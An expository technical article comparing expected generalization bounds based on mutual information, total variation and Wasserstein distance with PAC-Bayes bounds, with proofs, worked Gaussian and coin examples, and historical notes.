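# Expected generalization bounds in Wasserstein and total variation distance, and how they differ from PAC-Bayes bounds

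## The generalization gap and three ways to compare distributions

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The oldest family of bounds in statistical learning theory depends on how rich the set of available models is, regardless of the algorithm that chooses among them. In two newer families, the bound depends on how strongly the algorithm's output is tied to the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the Bayesian part is a distribution over models) date from the late 1990s and hold with high probability for the sample at hand. Expected generalization bounds apply to the average over all samples. They became common after about 2015 and use mutual information, total variation or Wasserstein distance to measure dependence.

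All of these bounds are motivated by overfitting. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates the problem with medical records that contain two biological markers and a diagnosis. A very wiggly boundary between sick and healthy patients can fit every training record but fail on new patients. A simple boundary makes a few mistakes on the training records and about as many on new ones.

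### Loss, risk and gap

Let S = (Z_1, …, Z_n) be a training sample drawn independently from an unknown distribution P_Z. The algorithm returns a hypothesis W, such as a classifier, a regression function or the weights of a neural network. A loss function ℓ(w,z) measures how poorly hypothesis w performs on example z. Classification typically uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and regression often uses the squared error.

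The population risk of w is its average loss on a fresh example, R(w) = E[ℓ(w,Z)], where E denotes an average over whatever is random. The empirical risk is its average loss on the training sample, R̂(w,S) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w,Z_i). The generalization gap is the difference:

gen(w,S) = R(w) − R̂(w,S).

We cannot compute the population risk because P_Z is unknown, but we can compute the empirical risk from the training data. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the empirical risk therefore gives an upper bound on the population risk.

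The gap averages to zero for a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive, but it may not when the algorithm uses S to choose W. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess labels at random, independently of each other, and the algorithm keeps the one with the fewest errors on 100 training examples. That classifier will typically have an error rate of about 34% on the training examples and 50% on new data.

A learning algorithm can be described as a conditional distribution P_{W|S}, which gives a distribution over hypotheses for each training sample s. This distribution is spread out if the algorithm uses random initialization, random batches or added noise, and concentrated on one point if the algorithm is deterministic. The PAC-Bayes literature calls it the posterior Q and compares it with a prior P, a reference distribution chosen without the sample. One natural prior is the marginal P_W, the distribution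 of the hypothesis averaged over all training samples. It depends on the unknown data distribution P_Z, so it is used in proofs more than it is computed.

A short calculation shows why distances between distributions come in. Let W′ be a draw from P_W that is independent of S. Since W′ never met the sample, its empirical risk is right on average, and its average population risk equals that of W. Hence

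E[gen(W,S)] = E[R̂(W′,S)] − E[R̂(W,S)].

Given S, both terms average the empirical risk on S, the first over P_W and the second over P_{W|S}. If the two distributions are close and the loss is regular enough, the averages must be close too.

A loss usually counts as tame enough if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it is L-Lipschitz in w, under a metric ρ on the hypotheses, which means that |ℓ(w,z) − ℓ(w′,z)| ≤ L·ρ(w,w′) for all w, w′ and every z. This condition is still standard. For example, *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) assumes it in this form for models that many devices train without pooling their data. With ordinary distance on the real line, the absolute error |w − z| is 1-Lipschitz. The squared error (w − z)² has a slope of magnitude 2|w − z|, so no finite L works on the whole line, though L =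 2 works when w and z both stay in [0,1]. The 0-1 loss jumps, so no L works for it under ordinary distance.

The other condition concerns how the loss varies with the example while the hypothesis stays fixed. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if

log E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ.

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition amounts to tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. By Hoeffding's lemma, any variable with values in [a,b] is (b−a)/2-sub-Gaussian. A loss can be sub-Gaussian without being Lipschitz in w, and the reverse. The 0-1 loss is 1/2-sub-Gaussian but discontinuous, so it is not Lipschitz. A loss that equals a heavy-tailed Z for every w is Lipschitz but not sub-Gaussian.

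### Relative entropy and mutual information

The relative entropy of Q with respect to P, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, is the average log-ratio of their densities, with the average taken under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = E_{W∼Q}[log(q(W)/p(W))].

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. The 2024 monograph by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrates this with a fair die and a trick die that lands only on even numbers. No number of rolls of the trick die can rule out the fair die, and the KL of the trick die relative to the fair die is log 2. A single odd roll of the fair die rules out the trick die, and the KL of the fair die relative to the trick die is infinite. In learning, the KL of the posterior relative to the prior is likewise infinite whenever the posterior puts mass where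 the prior has none.

Mutual information is the average relative entropy between the posterior and the marginal, I(W;S) = E_S[KL(P_{W|S}‖P_W)]. It is zero exactly when the hypothesis is independent of the sample, and it can be infinite for a deterministic algorithm with continuous weights. Of all reference distributions fixed in advance, P_W gives the smallest average KL. But P_W depends on P_Z, so a prior chosen without knowing P_Z generally gives a larger average.

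### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to one event:

TV(Q,P) = max over events A of |Q(A) − P(A)|.

*Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) describes events as tests that a random draw passes or fails. Total variation distance (TV) is then the largest difference between the pass rates under Q and P over all tests. The best test accepts the points where Q has the higher density, so TV equals half the integral of |q − p| and lies between 0 and 1. If a fair coin decides whether a draw comes from Q or P, the best possible guess of its source is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2.

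The Wasserstein distance W_1 needs a metric ρ, a notion of how far apart two hypotheses are. Picture Q as a pile of sand and P as the shape it must take. W_1 is the least average distance the sand has to travel. Formally, a coupling of Q and P is a joint distribution of two variables, X with distribution Q and Y with distribution P, and

W_1(Q,P) = min over couplings of E[ρ(X,Y)].

On the real line, W_1 can be computed without searching over couplings. Matching the mass of the two distributions in order from left to right is optimal, and W_1 equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves.

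The result that makes W_1 useful for generalization is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality: W_1 is also the largest difference in mean over all 1-Lipschitz functions,

W_1(Q,P) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E_Q[f] − E_P[f].

One direction of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is easy to prove. For any coupling of X ~ P and Y ~ Q, and any 1-Lipschitz f, E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E[ρ(X,Y)]. Minimizing over couplings gives the upper bound W_1(Q,P). The harder direction shows that some 1-Lipschitz f attains this bound. For an L-Lipschitz loss, moving from Q to P changes the mean by at most L·W_1(Q,P).

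Total variation is W_1 under the discrete metric, which sets ρ(w,w′) = 1 when w ≠ w′ and 0 otherwise. The expected distance between X and Y under a coupling is then the probability that X ≠ Y, and the smallest such probability over all couplings is TV. The dual form of W_1 gives the same value. A function is 1-Lipschitz under the discrete metric exactly when its values span a range of at most 1, and the function of this kind that best separates Q from P is the indicator of the best test's set A.

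Any loss with values in [a,b] is (b−a)-Lipschitz under the discrete metric, because its values differ by at most b − a. This includes the 0-1 loss, even though it is discontinuous. In *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021) use this observation to derive total variation bounds from Wasserstein bounds. They also note that, for other metrics, W_1 is at most TV times the diameter of the space (the greatest distance between two of its points), but there is no inequality in the other direction.

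Total variation (TV) and W_1 are both integral probability metrics, meaning that each is the largest difference in mean between two distributions over a fixed class of test functions. TV uses functions of limited range, and W_1 uses functions of limited slope. Relative entropy is not an integral probability metric.

### From relative entropy to total variation

TV seldom has a closed formula, while KL often does, so theorists like to bound the first by the second. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). Taking the smaller of the two at each point,

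TV(Q,P) ≤ √min{KL(Q‖P)/2, 1 − exp(−KL(Q‖P))}.

Both inequalities reduce to a bound for coins, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction in its proofs. If we record only whether a draw passes the best test A, we discard information, which cannot raise the relative entropy. So KL(Q‖P) is at least the relative entropy between two coins with heads probabilities Q(A) and P(A), which differ by exactly TV. Calculus shows that the relative entropy between these coins is at least 2·TV², which is Pinsker's inequality, and at least −log(1 − TV²), which rearranges to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

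For small KL, Pinsker's bound on TV is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber's by a factor of about √2. The two bounds cross at a KL of about 1.594 nats, where both are roughly 0.89 (*On f-Divergences*, 2018), and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter beyond that point. Pinsker's bound is vacuous from KL = 2 onward because it is at least 1 and TV never exceeds 1 (*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, 2024). Bretagnolle–Huber stays below 1 for every finite KL.

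For a single pair of distributions, the second inequality is hardly more informative than the trivial bound of 1 when the KL is large. It gives 0.93 at KL = 2 and 0.997 at KL = 5. It helps more when a bound averages many such terms, because a term with a very large KL then contributes at most 1, whereas under Pinsker's inequality it could dominate the average.

### Two Gaussians

To compare the three measures, suppose an algorithm's single output weight is distributed as N(0,σ²) in one case and N(0.1,σ²) in another. The relative entropy is 0.1²/(2σ²). For TV, Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, quote an exact formula for equal covariances. Here it gives the probability that a standard Gaussian lands within 0.1/(2σ) of zero. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) proves that W_1 is at least the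 distance between the means, with equality when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, so here W_1 is 0.1 whatever σ is.

| σ | KL | TV | Pinsker's bound on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV | W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 5 | just under 1 | 0.1 |

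With σ = 0.01, the centres are ten standard deviations apart and the curves barely overlap, so one draw is enough to tell which distribution it came from. TV measures only how well one draw can distinguish the distributions, so once the overlap is gone, it is almost the same whether the centres are 0.1 or 1,000 apart. KL keeps growing with the separation, but it measures the separation relative to σ, so it would also go to infinity if the centres stayed fixed and σ shrank to zero. W_1 measures how far the weight moved, in the weight's own units, whether or not the move could be detected.

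Which distance matters depends on the loss. If the loss is 1-Lipschitz, its mean differs by at most 0.1 between the two Gaussians, for every σ. If we know only that the loss lies in [0,1], the bound on the difference is TV, which is 0.04 in the first row and essentially 1 in the last. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0.05 shows that the difference can be this large, since its mean is near 0 under one of the narrow Gaussians and near 1 under the other. In the first row TV is smaller than W_1, so W_1 does not always give the tighter bound. For a loss that satisfies both conditions, we can use the smaller bound.

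W_1 can also be small when TV is large. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) compares the uniform distribution on [0,1] with the density 1 + sin(2πkx), which has k ripples. Nearly a third of the mass has to move to turn one into the other, but it moves a shorter distance as k grows. TV is 1/π, about 0.32, for every k, while W_1 is exactly 1/(2πk), about 0.0016 for k = 100.

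An invertible change of variables, such as a change of units, can change W_1 but not KL or TV. If every weight is multiplied by 100, KL and TV stay the same, because relabelling the points does not make two distributions easier to tell apart, but W_1 grows from 0.1 to 10. The Lipschitz constant L of the same loss is 100 times smaller in the new units, so the product L·W_1 does not change. Neither L nor W_1 therefore means much without the other.

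KL and TV also obey a data processing inequality: applying the same function to both variables cannot move their distributions further apart. The 2024 monograph gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of x·w, with weights drawn from N(1, 0.01²) or from N(1.1, 0.01²). The two weight distributions have TV close to 1, but the resulting distributions over classifiers are practically identical, because every positive weight gives the same classifier. A KL or TV bound for the weights therefore carries over to the functions they compute, though it is often loose there. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* notes that W_1 has no such inequality in general. For a W_1 bound to carry over, the map from weights to functions must also be Lipschitz.

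High dimension has much the same effect as low noise. If 10,000 independent weights, each with σ = 1, all shift by 0.1, the TV for each weight is only 0.04, but the joint distributions have a KL of 50 and a TV within a millionth of 1. The Euclidean W_1 also grows with the square root of the number of weights, reaching 10 here, but unlike TV it does not saturate.

### Three kinds of promise

Whatever the distance, a bound also has to say for whom it holds. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, distinguish three forms.

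An expected bound limits E[gen(W,S)], the gap averaged over repeated runs of the whole experiment, each with a new training sample drawn from P_Z and new algorithmic randomness. It does not bound the gap for any particular sample, and in general it cannot be converted into a bound that does.

A high-probability bound holds for the observed sample with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample. PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind usually limit the gap averaged over the posterior Q, and most hold for every posterior at once, so Q can be chosen after seeing the data. The term "high-probability" also implies that the bound grows only like log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 raises log(1/δ) from about 3 to about 10, whereas a bound proportional to 1/δ would become a thousand times larger.

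A single-draw bound limits the generalization gap of one hypothesis drawn from the posterior. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ jointly over the sample and the draw. For a deterministic algorithm, the posterior is concentrated on a single hypothesis, so the gap of the draw equals the average gap over the posterior.

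## Bounds built on relative entropy, 1998 to 2017

Alquier (2021) credits the original PAC-Bayes bounds to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and to McAllester in 1998. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) sought guarantees for algorithms that start from an informative prior, and wanted them to hold for every data distribution, whether or not the prior suited it. A poor prior makes the bound large but does not invalidate it.

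The simplest bound of this kind needs a countable set of hypotheses, a loss in [0,1] and Hoeffding's inequality. By Hoeffding's inequality, a hypothesis w fixed in advance has gen(w,S) ≥ ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Give each hypothesis a share δ·P(w) of the total failure probability δ, and solve exp(−2nε²) = δ·P(w) for ε. The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies

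gen(w,S) ≤ √((log(1/P(w)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

In the earlier example, 1,000 classifiers guess at random and the algorithm keeps the one that does best on 100 examples. With a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, this bound limits the gap to 0.22, while the actual gap is about 0.16.

The argument fails for continuous weights, because a continuous prior gives each single hypothesis probability zero, which makes log(1/P(w)) infinite. PAC-Bayes avoids this by bounding the average gap over a distribution Q on hypotheses, gen(Q,S) = E_{W∼Q}[gen(W,S)].

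### Changing the measure

The difficulty with gen(Q,S) is that Q depends on the sample. Averages under the prior P are much easier to handle, because P was there before the sample. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan converts one kind of average into the other. For any function f of the hypothesis for which E_P[exp(f)] is finite,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(f)].

The proof takes one line. Moving the KL to the left gives

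E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(exp(f)·p/q)] ≤ log E_Q[exp(f)·p/q] ≤ log E_P[exp(f)].

The first inequality is Jensen's, which applies because the logarithm is concave. The second holds because the factor p/q turns an average under Q into an average under P that omits the region where q = 0, and the omitted part can't be negative. Choosing f = log(q/p) gives equality, so no smaller right-hand side would hold for every f.

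For example, let A be a set of hypotheses with prior probability 1/1,000, and let f equal log 1,000 on A and zero elsewhere. Then E_P[exp(f)] is just under 2, and the inequality becomes 6.91·Q(A) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + 0.69. A posterior within 2 nats of the prior can therefore put at most 39% of its mass on A. In a learning problem, A could be the set of hypotheses whose empirical risk on the observed sample is far below their population risk. If the prior gives these hypotheses little weight, a posterior close to the prior cannot give them much weight either.

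### The PAC-Bayes bound

Suppose that the loss lies in [0,1] and P is any prior chosen without the sample. The classical PAC-Bayes bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every posterior Q satisfies

gen(Q,S) ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n−1))).

The proof below follows a lecture handout by Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), with one small repair. It uses the positive part of the gap, g(w) = max(gen(w,S), 0), where the handout uses the gap itself. Squaring the gap also makes large negative values count, and the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality does not control those.

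Begin with the change of measure. Fix the sample and apply Donsker–Varadhan to f(w) = 2(n−1)·g(w)². For every Q,

2(n−1)·E_Q[g²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log ξ(S), where ξ(S) = E_{W∼P}[exp(2(n−1)·g(W)²)].

The quantity ξ(S) is called an exponential moment. It varies with the sample but does not involve Q.

Now bound its average over samples. Because P does not depend on S, we can swap the order of averaging and take the average over S first, for one fixed w. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that g(w) exceeds x by exp(−2nx²). Writing the average as an integral over tail probabilities gives

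E_S[exp(2(n−1)·g(w)²)] ≤ 1 + ∫ 4(n−1)x·exp(2(n−1)x²)·exp(−2nx²) dx = 1 + (n−1) = n,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The two exponentials nearly cancel and leave exp(−2x²), which is why the proof uses 2(n−1) and not 2n: with 2n they would cancel entirely and the integral would diverge. Averaging over P as well gives E_S[ξ(S)] ≤ n.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so ξ(S) ≤ n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. When this holds, E_Q[g²] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) for every Q. The average gap is at most E_Q[g], and (E_Q[g])² ≤ E_Q[g²], so taking the square root gives the bound.

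The guarantee covers all posteriors at once because the only random event in the proof, ξ(S) ≤ n/δ, does not involve Q. Trying a thousand posteriors on the same sample and keeping the one with the smallest bound therefore requires no correction to the bound.

Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, state the bound in this form and attribute it to McAllester's 1998 paper. But according to McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, the 1998 theorem covered only posteriors that restrict the prior to a subset U and rescale it, for which the KL is log(1/P(U)), and the extension to arbitrary posteriors came in 1999. The 2003 version has log(1/δ) + log n + 2 in place of log(n/δ) and 2n − 1 in place of 2(n−1). McAllester proves it by maximizing a Q-average subject to a limit on an exponential average under P, without citing Donsker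 and Varadhan, and the maximum is the same KL expression.

Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened the bound by choosing a better function f. In place of the squared gap, Maurer uses n times the relative entropy between two coins, one with heads probability R̂(w,S) and the other with heads probability R(w). Its exponential moment is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, whereas the classical proof has n. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

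kl(R̂(Q,S)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n,

where kl is the relative entropy between the two coins and R̂(Q,S) and R(Q) are the risks averaged over Q.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the gap much like the classical one, but solving for R(Q) directly gives a tighter bound when the empirical risk is small. With n = 10,000, KL = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0108. The gap is then at most 0.073 if the empirical risk is 0.5, 0.028 if it is 0.02, and 0.011 if it is zero. The bound tightens because a Bernoulli variable with a mean near zero has small variance.

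No known version of the bound removes the remaining log √n without loosening another term. Maurer shows that the exponential moment is at least √n for any hypothesis with a 0-1 loss and a population risk strictly between 0 and 1, so a tighter estimate of that moment cannot remove the term. Other versions remove it or shrink it to log log n, but they multiply the KL by a constant above 1. As Maurer points out, this gives a worse bound whenever the KL grows faster than log n, which is the usual case in machine learning.

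### The mutual-information bound

The expected bounds came from a problem in data analysis. An analyst computes many statistics from one dataset and reports the most interesting. Even if each statistic is unbiased, the reported one usually is not, because the analyst chose it partly for its noise. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bounded this bias for any selection rule. Let φ_1, …, φ_m be the statistics, μ_1, …, μ_m their true means, and T the index of the reported one. If every φ_i is σ-sub-Gaussian, then

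|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ·√(2·I(T;φ)).

If the analyst picks T before seeing the data, the mutual information and the bias are both zero. At the other extreme, suppose that the φ_i are m independent Gaussians with mean zero and the analyst reports the largest. Every index is equally likely to be chosen, so the information is log m and the bound is σ√(2 log m). This is the known growth rate of the maximum of m Gaussians, so the inequality is nearly exact for large m. If the analyst instead reports one of the m_0 largest at random, the information falls to log(m/m_0) nats, which lowers the bound.

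The 1,000 random classifiers are another example, with empirical risks as the statistics. Each empirical risk on 100 examples is 0.05-sub-Gaussian, and the information is at most log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. The bound on the average gap is therefore 0.19, compared with a true value of about 0.16. If the algorithm instead draws one of the ten best at random, the information falls to at most 4.6 nats and the bound to 0.15. The classical PAC-Bayes bound at δ = 0.05, with a uniform prior, gives 0.27 for the single best classifier and 0.25 for the random draw from the top ten. Both are looser than the simple bound of 0.22 from the start of the section because, with few hypotheses and n only 100, the log n term adds more than the PAC-Bayes bound saves elsewhere.

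Russo and Zou worked with a finite list of statistics. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended their result to infinite hypothesis classes and replaced the list of empirical risks by the sample itself. If ℓ(w,Z) is σ-sub-Gaussian for every w, then

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ √(2σ²·I(W;S) / n).

The proof applies Donsker–Varadhan once, to distributions over pairs (w,s). Let Q be the joint distribution of W and S, and let P be the distribution of an independent pair W′ and S′ with the same marginals. Then KL(Q‖P) = I(W;S). Take f(w,s) = λ·gen(w,s) for a real number λ.

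For a fixed w, the gap gen(w,S′) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, each of them σ-sub-Gaussian. The average is (σ/√n)-sub-Gaussian, so log E[exp(λ·gen(w,S′))] ≤ λ²σ²/(2n). The limit is the same for every w, so it survives averaging over W′. Donsker–Varadhan then gives

λ·E[gen(W,S)] ≤ I(W;S) + λ²σ²/(2n) for every λ.

Setting λ = n·E[gen(W,S)]/σ² and rearranging gives the bound. This choice also works when the average gap is negative, so the bound holds for the gap's absolute value.

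Xu and Raginsky's own proof uses the empirical risk where this one uses the gap, and that step needs more care than it appears to. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, repeat an example in which the loss is w + z, z is Gaussian and W has the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The loss is 1-sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, but it has no mean once w varies too. The gap does not have this problem because w cancels out of it.

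Positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average gap. Xu and Raginsky also bound the average size of the gap, E|gen(W,S)|, which only requires replacing I(W;S) with I(W;S) + log 2 in their bound. Russo and Zou's earlier bound on the same quantity had a factor of 36 in front of the square root. For 10,000 examples, a loss in [0,1] and 100 nats of information, the earlier bound is about 2.6, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1, and the newer bound is 0.071.

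### Where the two proofs part

Both proofs apply Donsker–Varadhan to the generalization gap, but they account for the randomness of the sample at different points. The PAC-Bayes proof fixes the sample and compares two distributions over hypotheses. This leaves an exponential moment that depends on the sample, and controlling it with Markov's inequality adds a log(1/δ) term to the bound. The mutual-information proof compares distributions over hypothesis–sample pairs, so it averages over samples from the start. Its exponential moment is a fixed number, so the bound has no δ term, but it holds only on average and for one algorithm.

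The log n in the PAC-Bayes bound has a different cause. The mutual-information proof can choose the best λ at the end because I(W;S) and E[gen(W,S)] are fixed numbers. A PAC-Bayes proof can also use a function linear in the gap, and for a loss in [0,1] it gives

gen(Q,S) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

This bound has no log n term, but we have to fix λ before seeing the sample, and the best λ depends on the KL, which we learn only afterwards. Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and we tune λ for a KL of 100. If the KL is 100, the bound is 0.072, compared with 0.075 for the classical bound. If the KL is 400, the bound is 0.176, compared with 0.144 for the classical one. Squaring the gap removes the need to guess the KL but adds the log n term.

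The table compares the bounds for the same n and δ and a loss in [0,1]. The first column is KL(Q‖P) for the two PAC-Bayes bounds and I(W;S) for the expected bound. It shows Maurer's bound after applying Pinsker's inequality.

| Nats | Classical PAC-Bayes | Maurer | Xu and Raginsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.224 |

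When the KL and the mutual information are both 100 nats, a bound that holds for 95% of samples and for every posterior is only about 0.004 larger than a bound on the average over samples. In practice the KL and the mutual information usually differ, and the difference has an exact formula.

### The best prior is one nobody can compute

For any prior P chosen without the sample, the average KL splits into two parts:

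E_S[KL(P_{W|S}‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(P_W‖P).

To prove this, write the log-ratio inside the KL as a sum, with p denoting the density of each distribution:

log(p_{W|S}/p) = log(p_{W|S}/p_W) + log(p_W/p).

When we average over W and S together, the first term on the right becomes I(W;S) by definition. The second term depends only on W, whose marginal distribution is P_W, so its average is KL(P_W‖P). This is never negative and is zero only when P = P_W, so the marginal is the best prior on average, and any other prior increases the average by exactly this amount in nats.

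The average KL to a fixed prior can be much larger than the mutual information. In one example, the data are 10,000 draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the algorithm returns the sample mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. The sample mean also has standard deviation 0.01, so noise and signal have equal variance, and the mutual information is ½·log 2, about 0.35 nats. With a standard Gaussian prior, the average KL is 4.23 nats. The other 3.88 nats arise because the prior is too broad and in the wrong place. Removing them would require a narrow prior centred on 0.5, the unknown mean that the algorithm estimates.

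Xu and Raginsky look for the algorithm that minimizes E[R̂(W,S)] + I(W;S)/β, where β sets the balance between empirical risk and information. I(W;S) depends on P_W, which nobody can compute outside textbook problems, so they use the identity to replace I(W;S) with the upper bound E_S[KL(P_{W|S}‖P)], for a prior P of their choice. The solution is the Gibbs distribution, which reweights the prior by exp(−β·R̂(w,S)).

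McAllester had reached the same family by finding the posterior that minimizes the PAC-Bayes bound on a finite class. There, β depends on the KL at the optimum rather than being chosen freely. With 10,000 examples, a KL of 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 3,000, so a hypothesis whose empirical risk is 0.001 higher than another's gets about one-twentieth of the weight.

The Gibbs distribution also shows that a bound based on mutual information can be much looser than a direct one. For a loss in [0,1], Xu and Raginsky show that the mutual information between the sample and the output is at most 2β, which limits the average gap to √(β/n). A direct argument, which they quote from an earlier paper, limits it to β/(2n). With β = 100 and n = 10,000, the two limits are 0.1 and 0.005.

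### When the information is infinite

Without the noise, the algorithm in the Gaussian example returns the sample mean W = (1/n) Σ Z_i. Bu and colleagues show that its average gap under squared error is exactly 2σ²d/n for d-dimensional data with variance σ² in each dimension. With σ = 1, d = 1 and n = 10,000, the gap is 0.0002.

The mutual information is nonetheless infinite. For every sample, the posterior puts all its mass on one point, and the marginal P_W, a continuous Gaussian, gives that point probability zero, so the KL is infinite. Another obstacle is that the squared error is not sub-Gaussian with the same σ for all w. Capping the loss at 1 would fix this, but the mutual information would still be infinite.

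The PAC-Bayes bound is infinite for almost every sample, whatever prior we choose. A continuous prior gives every single point probability zero. Other priors can put positive mass on individual points, but only on countably many, and the sample mean of continuous data equals one of these with probability zero. The union bound at the start of the section failed on continuous weights for much the same reason.

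Adding noise makes the information and the bound finite again. If the noise has standard deviation τ, then I(W;S) = ½·log(1 + σ²/(nτ²)). With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and τ = 0.000001, the information is 9.2 nats, and for a loss in [0,1] the expected bound is 0.021. Each further tenfold cut in τ adds about 2.3 nats. So in one dimension the bound can still be usable when the noise is far too small to affect any prediction, even though it goes to infinity as τ goes to zero.

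In high dimension the bound from this remedy weakens, because the information adds up over the coordinates. With 10,000 examples, 10,000 independent coordinates, and noise as large as the sampling error, τ = 0.01, the total is 3,466 nats and the bound for a loss in [0,1] is 0.42. With τ = 0.001 the total is about 23,000 nats and the bound exceeds 1. Rounding the weights has similar limits. Xu and Raginsky note that an algorithm with k possible outputs has at most log k nats of information. A thousand weights stored as 32-bit numbers allow up to about 22,000 nats, which also gives a bound above 1 for 10,000 examples.

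Bounds based on relative entropy can also fail for algorithms that are not deterministic. Amit and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Livni and Moran that the classical PAC-Bayes theorem cannot give meaningful guarantees for all data distributions, even for linear classification in one dimension, which older methods based on uniform convergence handle easily. Other researchers have proved related lower bounds on mutual information in convex optimization. Bu and colleagues avoid the infinity in the Gaussian example by measuring the information that W carries about one training example at a time. Another solution is to replace relative entropy with total variation or W_1, both of which are finite between the point and the continuous distribution in this example.

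## The first total variation and Wasserstein bounds, 2015 to 2019

Total variation distance bounds how much the mean of a function with values in [0,1] can differ between two distributions, so it applies most easily to losses in [0,1]. Alabdulmohsin's *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* (2015) used it for such losses by measuring how strongly the hypothesis depends on a single training example, whereas mutual-information bounds measure its dependence on the whole sample.

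### One random training example

Let J be a uniformly random index between 1 and n, so that Z_J is a training example picked at random. On its own, Z_J has distribution P_Z, like any fresh example. Paired with W it behaves differently, because the algorithm saw Z_J before choosing W. The average empirical risk is E[ℓ(W,Z_J)], and the average population risk is E[ℓ(W,Z)] for a fresh Z independent of W. Hence

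E[gen(W,S)] = E[ℓ(W,Z)] − E[ℓ(W,Z_J)].

Both terms average the same function of a pair (w,z). The only difference is that the pair is independent in the first term and dependent in the second. Write T(U;V) for the total variation between the joint distribution of U and V and the product of their marginals. This quantity is zero when U and V are independent and never exceeds 1. For a loss in [0,1],

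|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ T(W;Z_J).

The largest average gap over all losses in [0,1] equals T(W;Z_J). Such a loss is a function of pairs (w,z), and so is a test for telling dependent pairs from independent ones. The best test is the loss that is 1 on pairs more likely under independence and 0 on the rest. Its average gap is the difference between its pass rates on independent and dependent pairs, which is the total variation distance by definition.

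Alabdulmohsin's 2015 theorem bounds the gap by T(W;Z_J) for every data distribution, but its converse covers only the worst case. It shows that some distribution and some loss bring the gap as close as we like to the largest value that T(W;Z_J) takes over all data distributions. *Towards a Unified Theory of Learning and Information* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) gives the equality for each fixed distribution, along with the loss that attains it. That loss depends on P_Z and on the algorithm, so it may be very different from the losses used in practice, for which the gap can be much smaller.

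Alabdulmohsin calls a small T(W;Z_J) "uniform generalization". Uniform generalization is uniform over all losses for one algorithm, whereas uniform convergence is uniform over all hypotheses for one loss.

In a simple example, the sample is n flips of a fair coin and W is the fraction of heads. Given W, a random training flip is heads with probability W and a fresh flip is heads with probability 1/2, so the total variation between them is |W − 1/2|. Its average is about 1/√(2πn), or 0.004 for n = 10,000. Always predicting the more common outcome in the sample has an expected generalization gap of this size, because the prediction is wrong on half of new flips but slightly fewer than half of the training flips. The mutual information between W and the sample is about 5.3 nats, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is 0.016, four times as large.

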